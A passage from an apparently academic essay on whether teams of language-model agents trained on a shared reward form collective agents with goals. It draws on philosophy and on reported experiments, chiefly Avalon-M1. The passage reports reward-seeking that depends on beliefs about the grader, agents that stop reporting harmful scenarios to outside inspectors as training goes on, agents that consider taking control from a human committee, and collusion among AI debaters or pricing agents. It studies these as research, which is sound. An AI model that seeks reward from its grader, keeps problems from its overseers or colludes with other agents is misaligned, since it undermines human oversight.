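So a policy can come to act on what it believes will earn reward, and it may do so more as training goes on. The method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both. Their results also count against inferring a motive from the training history. The two versions came from the same run, but beliefs about the grader shifted the later one's behaviour by 78 percentage points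 and the earlier one's by only 16.

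## The view that a group has a goal if the goal predicts its behaviour

On the third view of group goals, a team has a goal if we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that goal, and if the predictions still hold when circumstances change. A shepherd can predict that a sheepdog will run round a wall after a stray by supposing that it is trying to gather the flock, without knowing how the dog was bred or trained. Similarly, training may explain how a team came to have a goal, but the successful predictions justify saying that it has one.

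This removes the problem of doubles that troubled the selection view. Teams that behave identically have the same goals, whatever their histories.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it taking the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly in light of them. This usually works better than physical laws for predicting a person or a dog, though physical laws work best for a volcano. Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, as *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) explains.

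Social scientists often take the intentional stance towards groups. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and theorists of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. On this view, the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment don't have a goal as a group, because supposing that they share one explains nothing about them.

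But a prediction can come true for the wrong reason. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone who thought the rock wanted to stop the water would correctly predict that the pipe stays blocked. That idea fails only when circumstances change, since the rock would not adjust to block a wider pipe.

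### Acting differently if the world worked differently

Kenton and colleagues therefore count something as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

The main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so when the mouse chooses to go left or right, it reaches that side only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. An experimenter then swaps the two probabilities and gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. If the mouse switches to going left, the cheese was the reason it went right before.

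The mouse will also change its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. But if the experimenter makes its chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that works out which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions are for.

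### Describing several agents as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form one agent with goals that none of them has. They count a group as a collective agent if one can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

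A causal game represents a group as a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows for causal influence. Every item in the diagram has a mechanism, which fixes how that item depends on its causes. The mechanism of a test score is the way the grader works, and the mechanism of a decision is a policy. Policies can depend on other mechanisms. For example, a writer that maximises the team's score may need a new policy if the grader or a checker's policy changes. The checker's best policy may in turn depend on the writer's, so a solution of the game is a set of mutually consistent policies.

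In this framework, a decision-maker is an agent only relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. It qualifies if its policy meets the standard whatever the other mechanisms are. The usual standard is best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given all the other mechanisms.

This definition makes everything an agent. If the utility is the same for every outcome, every policy maximises it, and the rock is perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same observations in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition, but a team that adopted some arbitrary way of working for each new environment would satisfy it and still maximise a constant utility. To predict anything, the goal must also rule some behaviour out.

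The remaining step is to say when a model with one agent correctly describes a group of several. It takes two translations. One, $\tau$, turns what happens in the detailed model into what happens in the simple one. The other, $\omega$, turns changes to the detailed model's mechanisms into changes to the simple model's. If $y$ is a change to the detailed model, $V$ stands for what happens there and $V^*$ for what happens in the simple model, the two models must satisfy

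$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big).$$

We can change the separate agents, let them settle and then translate the result, or we can translate the change first and let the single agent respond. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities for every change that has a translation, and also when nothing changes. If there are several solutions, both models must have the same set of them. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simple model a strong abstraction if, in addition, every possible change to it corresponds to a possible change in the detailed model.

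### An actor and a critic

The first example is the actor-critic algorithm, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, while the critic's payoff depends on how close that prediction comes to the actual reward.

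Neither the actor nor the critic maximises reward. If the critic's predictions were wrong and never changed, the actor would keep following them however little reward it got. The critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

The pair does maximise reward, however. Suppose going right leads to state B 70% of the time and going left leads there 20% of the time. Otherwise, the actor ends up in state A. State B brings a reward 90% of the time and state A only 10%. An accurate critic predicts a 66% chance of reward for going right and 26% for going left, so the actor goes right. If the developer swaps the two states' reward rates, the predictions become 34% and 74%, and the actor goes left. A single agent whose goal was reward would make the same switch.

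Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a coarser description could treat the pair as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues object that the suggestion lacked an argument, and supply one by proving that the model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the model with two. This matters for safety analysis because a researcher who applied the standard single-agent method for spotting incentives to each part separately would conclude that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the whole system does.

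The proof assumes that the critic predicts as well as it can. Early in training, when its predictions are still poor, the pair may not respond to a change in rewards as a reward-maximiser would.

### Two agents with the same payoff

An actor and a critic have different payoffs, but even agents that share a payoff can fail to act as one. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair can stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 and 1. The detailed model with two agents has a solution that the simple model with one agent lacks, so the pair isn't a collective agent that maximises the shared payoff.

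The same is true of the hunters who learned to hunt hare under a shared reward. An observer who predicted that the pair would maximise their joint score would be wrong.

Whether the single-agent model fits depends on the standard of rationality. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, each agent assumes that the other will respond to its choice in the best way. Both agents then choose 1, and the model fits. Jørgensen and colleagues note that different standards may matter for agents that interact with copies of themselves, as agents with shared weights do.

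Kenton and colleagues' algorithm makes the opposite error. It assigns decisions to one agent if they serve the same payoff, so it counts a human and a robot assistant that share a goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. A shared reward is thus poor evidence about whether a team is one agent, because agents with the same payoff may or may not choose as a single agent would.

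### Countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the approach on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on its level of pollution, $q_c$. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total, $Q_W$. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}\,q_c-b_{ci}\,q_c^2-d_{ci}\,Q_W^2,$$

where $a_{ci}$, $b_{ci}$ and $d_{ci}$ differ from citizen to citizen. The experimenters lowered the citizens' values of $a_{ci}$, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium. They then tried to predict it with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate the citizens' new preferences into the countries' preferences, and the experimenters tested it on another 500. For comparison,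 a baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG voting, payments give each citizen a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so the country behaves exactly as a single agent would. The simulation therefore only confirms the algebra. The algebra doesn't guarantee this result for median voting, so the low error there is more informative.

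Even so, the comparison is a weak test of whether the countries are agents. The baseline ignores the change, so any method that learned how votes respond to preferences would beat it. The assumption that countries are agents also rules out very little here. Let $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ be the country's counterparts of the citizens' parameters. For any pollution levels, setting $A_c/B_c$ to $2\big(q_c+(D_c/B_c)\,Q_W\big)$ makes those levels an equilibrium. The network received the changes to all 1,000 citizens and could adjust every country's $A_c/B_c$, so it could have fitted almost any rule with a definite result. A harder test would be to make each country's preferences depend only on its own citizens, and then check whether the model predicts how the country reacts to changes abroad.

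Under the random-dictator rule, a citizen chosen by lot decides for the country. The model fails under this rule, and the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that most of the error comes from the lottery. After any one draw, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences, but it has no single goal that lasts from one draw to the next. A permanent dictator would make the country predictable again, but its goal would be the dictator's. Similarly, if the agent acting as chief executive made every decision in an organisation like those in *Avalon-M1*, we could predict the organisation's behaviour from a goal, but one member would already have that goal.

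### What unresponsive members cannot do

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules some collective agents out. Their Proposition 16 holds that a group's decision cannot be that of a non-trivial agent under these conditions:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The policies of the group's members stay the same whatever changes elsewhere.
- The translation into the simple model keeps apart all the situations that the group's decision responds to.

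The proof starts with any two settings of everything outside the group in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, someone could bring about both settings in the detailed system. The members follow the same policies in both, so they respond in the same way to the same observations. The simple model must agree with the detailed one, so the group's policy is also the same in both settings. Since this holds for any two settings, the group never adapts, so it is at most a trivial agent.

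The condition about keeping situations apart rules out responses that are only apparent. Suppose the checker always reports syntax errors and never reports logic errors, but the simple model records only whether the code is faulty. If the writer starts to make more logic errors, the checker will seem to have become less responsive to faulty code, although its policy has not changed.

So if the other conditions hold, a group can behave flexibly only if at least one member is flexible. Having flexible members isn't enough, though, since the two agents that both chose 0 respond well to each other but still don't act as one agent that maximises their payoff.

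Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results can provide assurance about AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method depends on the debaters being opponents, so it could fail if they colluded and acted as one agent with an aim other than truthful argument.

### Retraining as the source of the response

Suppose the developer changes the repair team's environment so that messages arrive only after the team has handed in its work, and the agents cannot detect the delay. If the weights are frozen, the checker keeps sending reports that arrive too late, and the score falls. If training continues, late reports no longer increase the reward, so updates favour other behaviour that does, such as the checker writing its corrections straight into the shared files. Retraining has changed the policies because the agents' actions now have different effects.

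Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. By the same reasoning, they conclude that in reinforcement learning a trained policy with frozen weights is in general not an agent, while the training process is.

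Proposition 16 shows that a group of fixed policies lacks responsiveness, which retraining seems able to supply. This is an inference, since neither Kenton and colleagues nor Jørgensen and colleagues make this claim about teams retrained on their own rollouts. If it is right, the agent is the team together with its training process, and the goal that best predicts its behaviour is a high score.

This conclusion resembles the selection view, but it doesn't depend on the past. A team's habits keep their selected effects after training ends, at least on Millikan's account, but the larger agent exists only while someone would still retrain the team if its circumstances changed.

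It is also doubtful that this gives the group a goal. The larger agent includes the grader, the update rule and perhaps the developer, and the same training would adapt a single agent working alone in much the same way. To attribute the goal to the group, we would need to show that the group responds by itself.

Training may also adapt too poorly to a change in rewards to count as a best response. Suppose the two hunters share a reward and have learned to choose hare almost every time, and the developer doubles the reward for catching a stag together. Each hunter's policy will still learn to avoid stag, because its partner almost never chooses it. A single agent that maximised the joint score would switch to stag at once. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for looser standards of rationality, including ones based on gradient learning, so it may still be possible to model the hunters as one agent.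 But we could no longer predict their behaviour just by working out which choices would bring the highest joint score.

A more basic limit, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that these models describe equilibria and not learning. They specify which policies fit together, whatever algorithm the agents used to reach them, but not how updates move a team from one policy to another. They also miss cases in which agents that learn at the same time cycle through strategies and never settle. We can use the models to compare where retraining ends up before and after a change, but not to follow the selection loop as it runs.

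### Frozen weights and changing notes

A frozen language model can still adapt to what it reads. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that uses a frozen language model to work with linked records. The agent keeps a set of rules, each consisting of a condition and the change that follows. It finds these rules by editing a field, such as the quantity on an order line, and looking for changes it did not make itself, such as a new total. When the record system starts to work differently, the agent adapts only by adding, refining or retiring rules.

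A team could do the same with a shared file. Suppose the repair team keeps notes between attempts, and an agent records that messages are arriving too late. In the next attempt, the checker reads the note and writes its corrections into the files. The team has responded to the change without any update to its weights.

Whether Proposition 16 applies to this team depends on whether we treat the notes as something the agents observe or as part of their policies. If the agents observe the notes, their policies are fixed rules for acting on them, and the condition about fixed policies holds. If the notes are part of the policy, the policy has changed and the proposition no longer excludes a collective agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly accept that, in their own method, the choice of variables affects what counts as a decision or a payoff. Including the notes in the policy seems more useful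 for predicting a deployed team over many attempts, because the notes carry the team's adaptation from one attempt to the next.

### List and Pettit's conditions

Some philosophers think that predictive success could never be enough to give a group a goal. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's objection that a person's intentions reside in a conscious mind, whereas a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense and its actions always originate in its members. Supporters of the predictive view can reply that they never claimed that groups have conscious minds. The objection is also less useful to an individualist when the members are language models, because if the models aren't conscious, then by Velasquez's reasoning their intentions are also only "as-if".

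List takes a position between these two, based on his earlier work with Philip Pettit. In his view, an intentional agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it must be able to act on its environment on the basis of both. The members of a group agent may disagree and need not share its beliefs or goals. List does not reject Dennett's test, but his conditions are more demanding than the purely behavioural approach of Jørgensen and colleagues, because they concern what happens inside the group as well as what it does.

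List's argument that group agents are real also requires more than useful predictions. He argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. List thinks this gives us reason to ascribe goals to firms and states, but not to groups of workers on strike or villagers who provide a public good together, because their individual goals explain what they do.

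So teamwork alone is not enough to give a group a goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) distinguishes groups of language-model agents that act as integrated units from loose collections of agents, and treats synergy as a structural relation between the parts and the whole. A repair team might have a lot of synergy and still be like the villagers, with each agent just doing its part.

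To meet the condition about representation, a trained team would need a shared record that guides its members, and its list of failing tests could be one. Suppose someone wrongly deletes a test from the list and the team stops working on that test, even though one agent's context shows that it still fails. The list would then be acting as the team's belief about what remains to be done.

The team would also need a separate state that sets its target, such as a shared statement of which tests have to pass. If someone removed a test from that statement, the team should leave the test failing even though the list correctly showed the failure. The developer's reward shaped the weights, but that alone doesn't make it this state, since the agents may never see it.

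Finally, the team would need a way to act on the list and the target. Fourie describes Peter French's argument that a corporation is an agent because its organisational chart and decision rules combine individuals' acts into a corporate decision. A trained team might have a similar procedure for comparing the list with the target, assigning the remaining work and settling disputes. But if one agent's plan determined every step, we could explain the team's behaviour by that agent's goal, as with the permanent dictator.

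An individualist could object that even in a team with all of this, each agent merely reads some files and acts on them. An observer could in principle predict the team's behaviour from the agents' weights and contexts, just as one could predict a firm's behaviour from the minds of its staff. List's test is whether our best explanations need the group's goal. They probably would if the team kept working towards the same target after the developer replaced some of its members and reassigned their roles, while predictions based on the individual agents had to be redone after each change.

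## Does training on a shared reward produce a collective aim that carries over?

A developer can compare the three views by saving a team's weights at several points in a training run, then giving each saved version new tasks without the shared reward or any further training.

On the selection view, or at least Millikan's version of it, the team keeps the goal it acquired through its history. Habits that spread because they raised the joint score should reappear on tasks like the training tasks, but the view doesn't predict what the team will do where those habits don't apply. If training selects only policies, we have no reason to expect a single aim to carry over. The policy has learned different responses to different contexts, and more training might make it more helpful in one and more cautious in another. The predictive view makes the prediction most open to refutation, that a team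 aiming at the best joint outcome should find a way to reach it in an unfamiliar setting, and that we should be able to predict the team's choices in several settings from that one goal.

### What the reward paid for

The most detailed evidence comes from Avalon-M1, which Zarov and colleagues trained at the company General Reasoning. They first trained a base model of 120 billion parameters to imitate 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 environments. Most of the rollout budget went to teams that shared one advantage, and a fifth went to single agents. On 16 benchmarks outside the training set, the average score across all team sizes, including single agents, rose from 46.3% after the imitation stage to 51.8% after reinforcement learning.

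Training directly rewarded having colleagues, because teams lost reward when they left places for specialists empty. Putting one specialist at the centre of the team, reviewing a colleague's work and offering help all became more common, even though training did not directly reward them.

In the 15 environments where teams built software, lead roles such as "Lead Engineer" made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. The leads did more building than managing. A lead made twice as many calls to production tools as other specialists did, and spent only 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The other specialists organized their work around the lead's. In teams with at least three specialists, each of the others read the lead's record 15 times as often as a peer's.

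The penalty for empty places may still have contributed to these patterns. A team that must fill eight places has to find work for eight agents in one set of files, and one way to do that is to have a central builder with testers and reviewers around it. The software also assigns a chief executive from the start, and the model had already been trained on text about human companies. Zarov and colleagues accept that such influences may explain many of their findings, and they note that teams of frozen models have also formed hierarchies.

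Their analysis of coordination comes closest to showing the feedback itself. They compared the advantages of rollouts of the same task with the share of working time that agents spent on messages, hiring and shared documents. Teams with places for two to four specialists did best when coordination took 5–15% of their time, and teams with places for five to eight did best at 15–20%. Teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, as did teams that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating.

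We would expect this if updates kept coordination at a useful level. But the effects are small, and a team may talk more because it is already in trouble. There is no similar comparison for reviews or leads, and Zarov and colleagues say that how much each practice contributes to performance remains unresolved. The growth of these habits is well documented, but the claim that they grew because they helped is still mostly inferred from how training works.

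### Habits on new tasks

The same changes appeared on benchmarks that were not part of training.

| Pattern | Training environments | Benchmarks outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Hires with a lead role, in software and engineering tasks | 1% to 11% | 2% to 8.2% |
| Opening plans that divide the code by component | 71% to 36% | 62% to 17% |
| Teams with at least one peer review | 40% to 67% | 64–87% at the end |

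The second figure for lead roles comes from EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems with a fixed 12-hour limit. Because of that limit, the rise there can't simply reflect longer episodes, which may explain part of the growth of reviews in training.

Some of these habits appeared even where teams seem to gain nothing from them. On SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard), a coding benchmark, Avalon-M1 solved 23.5% of tasks with places for eight specialists and 27.5% as a single agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, the figures were 41.6% and 48.3%. The benchmark scores include no penalty for empty places, so a chief executive aiming only for the best score, and judging its team accurately, could have worked alone. The gaps are two tasks out of 51 and six out of 89, too few to show that teams do worse. Still, they fit a habit of hiring that continues without the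 reward for it better than they fit a team that chooses whatever organisation scores best.

On other tasks the organisation clearly helped. It scored 37.0% on JobBench, a test of professional work, while a single agent scored 21.4%. Zarov and colleagues also ran eight agents independently and had another copy of the model choose among their answers, which gave a score of 25.2%. Dividing the work therefore helped more on JobBench than making eight separate attempts. Across the 14 benchmarks where they made this comparison, however, the organisation's average lead was less than a percentage point. Its main advantage was speed, since the independent agents took about 1.8 times as long.

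These results show that ways of working carry over, but not yet whether the group has an aim or only a set of habits. On benchmarks of this kind, the habits are usually a sensible way to get the work done, so either could explain the behaviour.

### Games in which each agent has its own payoff

Zarov and colleagues also tested saved versions of the model, from step 50 onwards, on several games unlike its training tasks. In the public goods game, players keep their tokens or put them into a common pool. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. In the stag hunt, eight agents chose stag or hare in each of three rounds. Choosing hare always earned four tokens, while stag succeeded only if at least six agents chose it. In a third game, agents could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against a rival team or put them into a pool that benefited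 both teams.

| Measure | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share contributed, no punishment | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods: share contributed, with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: share choosing stag | 98% | Falling | 56% |
| Tokens spent against the rival team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |

Whether contributions fell in the public goods game depends on which versions we compare. They ended well below their peak but almost exactly where they had been at step 50. Play within each game changed in a more informative way. Every version began generously, but from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of runs, up from 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed high throughout, so the later versions could still cooperate. But punishment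 also makes contributing the sensible choice for a player who cares only about its own tokens, so these high contributions don't show that the players cared about the group.

The share of agents choosing stag fell much more steadily. The average number of successful rounds, out of three, fell from 2.97 to 1.47. If each agent in the final version had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, at least six of the eight would have done so in only about 24% of rounds. The actual success rate was 49%, so agents tended to make the same choice as each other in a given round. Nearly all of them chose stag in some rounds, and too few did in others. One agent at step 180 reasoned that only four had chosen stag in the first round and that joining them again was too risky. With partners like these, hare was a reasonable choice for each agent, even though all eight could have done better by choosing stag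 together.

The agents did not justify this caution in selfish terms. The share whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, while explicitly self-interested language did not increase. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It lasted where it was enforced or where it brought a benefit within the episode, and it declined where it depended on trust.

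Two other games only partly fit this reading. Agents sharing a fishery asked for roughly the sustainable catch at every stage of training, and the stock never collapsed. In the other game, the air in a shelter would last only if two of the eight crew members left and died. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. Enough agents left in all 270 runs up to step 190, but in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the agents chosen by lot stayed, nobody replaced them and the air ran out.

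In the games, agents must also choose between their own interests and the group's, a choice they never faced when training on a single shared advantage. An Avalon-M1 agent had no training reward of its own that could conflict with the team's. Training could make helping more likely because it raised the joint score, but there were no cases where it could favour agents that would help at their own expense. A policy could therefore learn excellent teamwork without learning what to do when an agent's interests conflict with its group's.

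### Refusing harm and reporting it

Three other scenarios tested whether teams would do something harmful and whether they would tell a human about it. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the last, other agents pressed the team to get credit for work it had not done by joining a cyberattack on a simulated service.

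The agents kept refusing throughout, but their reporting changed much more. No agent took control from the committee in 300 runs, at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage, and no agent joined the attack.

| Scenario | Reporting at step 50 | Later in training | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control: runs with a report to an inspector | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
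| Doctored report: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 | 53% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 | 0% |

The declines in the first and last scenarios persisted. With the doctored report, the rate recovered, and its change between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant. In most versions the agents still recognised that something was wrong. At step 200, 91% of agents in the control scenario considered taking over before deciding not to. But in the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs in which any agent considered alerting the evaluations team fell from at least 97% up to step 180 to 70% at step 200.

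Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity" and suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. Agents learned to raise problems with colleagues and the chief executive, and nobody outside the team could help them score. If that is right, the agents lost the habit of looking outside the team, and we needn't suppose that they were protecting it. Two other results count against loyalty to the team as the explanation. The agents refused to sign the report or join the attack, though a team that put its own success first would have had reasons to do either. Engineers also went back to telling the regulator, which growing loyalty would not explain. Zarov and colleagues state that their experiments do not isolate the cause.

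### Other explanations for the changes

To attribute these changes to the shared reward, we would need a second training run with the same starting model, environments and software in which each agent earned only its own reward. Zarov and colleagues report no such run in the main text or appendices. They say they lacked the resources for a matched run with single agents only. Their software already records which agent's action earned each reward, so a run on individual rewards seems feasible.

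The earliest version tested in the games had already gone through a quarter of the reinforcement learning, so we don't know how the model played before that training began. All the results also come from one training run. The significance tests compare versions of the model saved during that run, and a run with a different random seed might have produced different swings.

Cooperation can also fall after training that doesn't involve teams. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of language models after pretraining, after imitation of demonstrations, and after further optimisation for preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. When players could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation averaged over six games fell by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after imitation and 11 after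 the final stage.

This makes ordinary training a possible cause of the decline in Avalon-M1, but the details fit poorly. Most of the change that Liu and colleagues found was already present after imitation, whereas Avalon-M1 changed during reinforcement learning. One of their games, Assurance, resembles the stag hunt in that players either join a project that needs enough contributors or take a sure payoff. With forty rounds visible, the average rate of joining was about 87% in the pretrained models, 76% after imitation and 78% after the final stage. The final stage therefore raised the rate slightly, while Avalon-M1's rate of choosing stag fell by 42 points. The models and games differ, so this comparison weakens the explanation without ruling it out.

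More reasoning might also have made the agents less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in public goods games. In the stag hunt, the reasoning of Avalon-M1's agents grew from about 700 words each to about 1,100 as they became more cautious. If longer deliberation makes an agent dwell on what others might fail to do, reinforcement learning on hard problems could produce this caution under either kind of reward.

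Language models can learn to coordinate in games they are optimised for. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports optimising small models towards a social objective in the games they were playing. In one game, where a group succeeds if enough members contribute, Qwen3-4B went from never succeeding to succeeding in at least 99% of cases under each of two methods. Under one of these methods, exactly the right number contributed in only 18% of cases, so the group usually succeeded with more contributors than it needed. Because the models were optimised for these games, the results don't show whether the cooperation would transfer. But they make it harder to attribute Avalon-M1's results to an inability of language models to coordinate.

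### Teams trained by other methods

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of transfer in *MAPoRL*. They trained small language models to answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over three turns. A separate verifier model estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Each agent's reward combined the verifier's score for its own answer with the average score of everyone's later answers, so an agent gained if its answer helped the others. The agents' rewards overlapped but were not identical, unlike those in Avalon-M1. The method also gives each agent its own weights.

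After training on problems about whether one sentence follows from another, Park and colleagues tested groups of three agents on school mathematics.

| Trained on → tested on | Models | First turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference → mathematics | Untrained | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| Sentence inference → mathematics | Trained | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics → sentence inference | Untrained | 48.2% | 46.8% |
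| Mathematics → sentence inference | Trained | 48.2% | 50.7% |

The first-turn scores are the same because training began with the second turn. In a related test on the training tasks, the trained models did about as well as the original model when they saw the question without any earlier answers. The improvement therefore came from learning to use a discussion rather than learning more mathematics.

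Training together may matter for this skill. Park and colleagues analysed a simplified game in which collaborating lowers an agent's reward at first but raises it if the agents together collaborate enough. An agent that learned against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more, although this result comes from calculating an equilibrium, not from simulating their learning. In the simplest version of the game, an agent does best to collaborate only if its partner collaborates often enough. This cooperation is conditional from the start, much like the behaviour of Avalon-M1's agents in the stag hunt.

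Imitating good discussions did not have the same effect. Park and colleagues collected 12,800 discussions between untrained models and kept the tenth with the best final answers. Models trained on these scored about 11 percentage points lower than the originals in both the second and third turns. A discussion can reach the right answer without much useful collaboration, so selecting by final answer may keep many discussions with little to learn from.

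This skill doesn't by itself show that the agents have a collective aim. A better answer served both the agent and the group, so the tests never showed what an agent would do if helping the group made its own result worse. The transfer also may not depend on rewarding teams. Chen and colleagues, whose models shared ratings to choose the best option, found much larger gains on new tasks when they rewarded informative messages than when they rewarded the team's result alone.

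A team can improve when only one member learns. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had several agents propose solutions and trained only the central agent that chose among them. The team's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 59.2% to 62.9%. Someone who saw only the team's results might think the whole group had learned to work together, though the other agents had not changed.

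### The three views without the training reward

Avalon-M1's behaviour on new tasks gives the selection view some support. Reviews and central builders became more common during training and then appeared on tasks that gave no training reward, much as we would expect of selected traits. But on this view the team's goal is a high grade on its training tasks, which is little help in predicting what the agents will do in a stag hunt. A defender could reply that we can't predict what a heart will do in a jar from its function either. The defender can then still say the team has this goal, but has conceded that it doesn't predict behaviour outside the conditions of selection.

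The mixed results are consistent with the view that training selects policies. One set of weights can make agents more helpful in a software project, less spiteful towards a rival team and more cautious in a stag hunt, without any aim that unites these changes. But the view would have been just as consistent with stag choices staying at 98%, so such results can't count strongly in its favour without a more specific account of what the policy learned.

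These tests can contradict the predictive view. If the agents in the stag hunt formed a group that aimed at its highest joint payoff, they would choose stag. That prediction was nearly perfect at step 50 but poor at step 200, after more training on shared rewards. Assuming the same goal also fails to predict behaviour in the two-team game, where the pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1% of the tokens. In most of these games, a better prediction is that each agent will cooperate when it expects enough others to cooperate, which is a rule about individual agents.

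None of this rules out a collective aim when the agents share a workspace and a task. But Zarov and colleagues report no experiment in which they obstructed a team, for example by removing its lead partway through a project, to see whether the others still reached the same result.

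## Is collusion kept up by its benefit to the group?

Unlike the agents in *Avalon-M1*, competing sellers have no shared reward. Each earns only its own profit and can take the others' customers by undercutting them. Colluding to keep prices high still benefits the group, because every seller earns more, at the customers' expense.

In the earlier example of two teams, individual payoffs made helping decline. Collusion can survive even when each seller is rewarded individually, because sellers meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past prices.

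### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers split a profit of 10 in every period in which both charge the high price. If one charges slightly less, it takes the whole market and earns almost 10 in that period. The other follows a strategy that economists call a grim trigger. It charges the high price until it is undercut, then cuts its price to cost for good, so neither seller earns anything afterwards.

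Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor $d$, which is how much one unit of profit in the next period is worth to the seller now. Colluding for ever is worth $5+5d+5d^2+\dots$, which adds up to $5/(1-d)$. Collusion therefore holds if

$$\frac{5}{1-d}\ \ge\ 10,\qquad\text{that is, if } d\ge 0.5.$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, colluding is worth 100 and undercutting about 10. At 0.35, colluding is worth only 7.7, so undercutting is better.

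The group's gain affects each seller only through that seller's own future profit. Suppose the sellers split the 10 into 8 and 2. Their total gain is the same as before, but the seller with the smaller share will keep colluding only if $2/(1-d)$ is at least 10, so the discount factor $d$ must be at least 0.8. At 0.7, only the equal split lasts. Adding sellers also raises the threshold. With $n$ equal sellers it is $1-1/n$, which is two thirds for three sellers and three quarters for four.

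If the threat of a price war works, the war never happens. This resembles Pettit's virtual selection, in which feedback acts only on lapses, except that a rival can respond to a lapse at once, without retraining. The condition assumes that sellers know what undercutting would cost them, but a program that learns by trial and error has to find that out.

### Sellers that learned by trial and error

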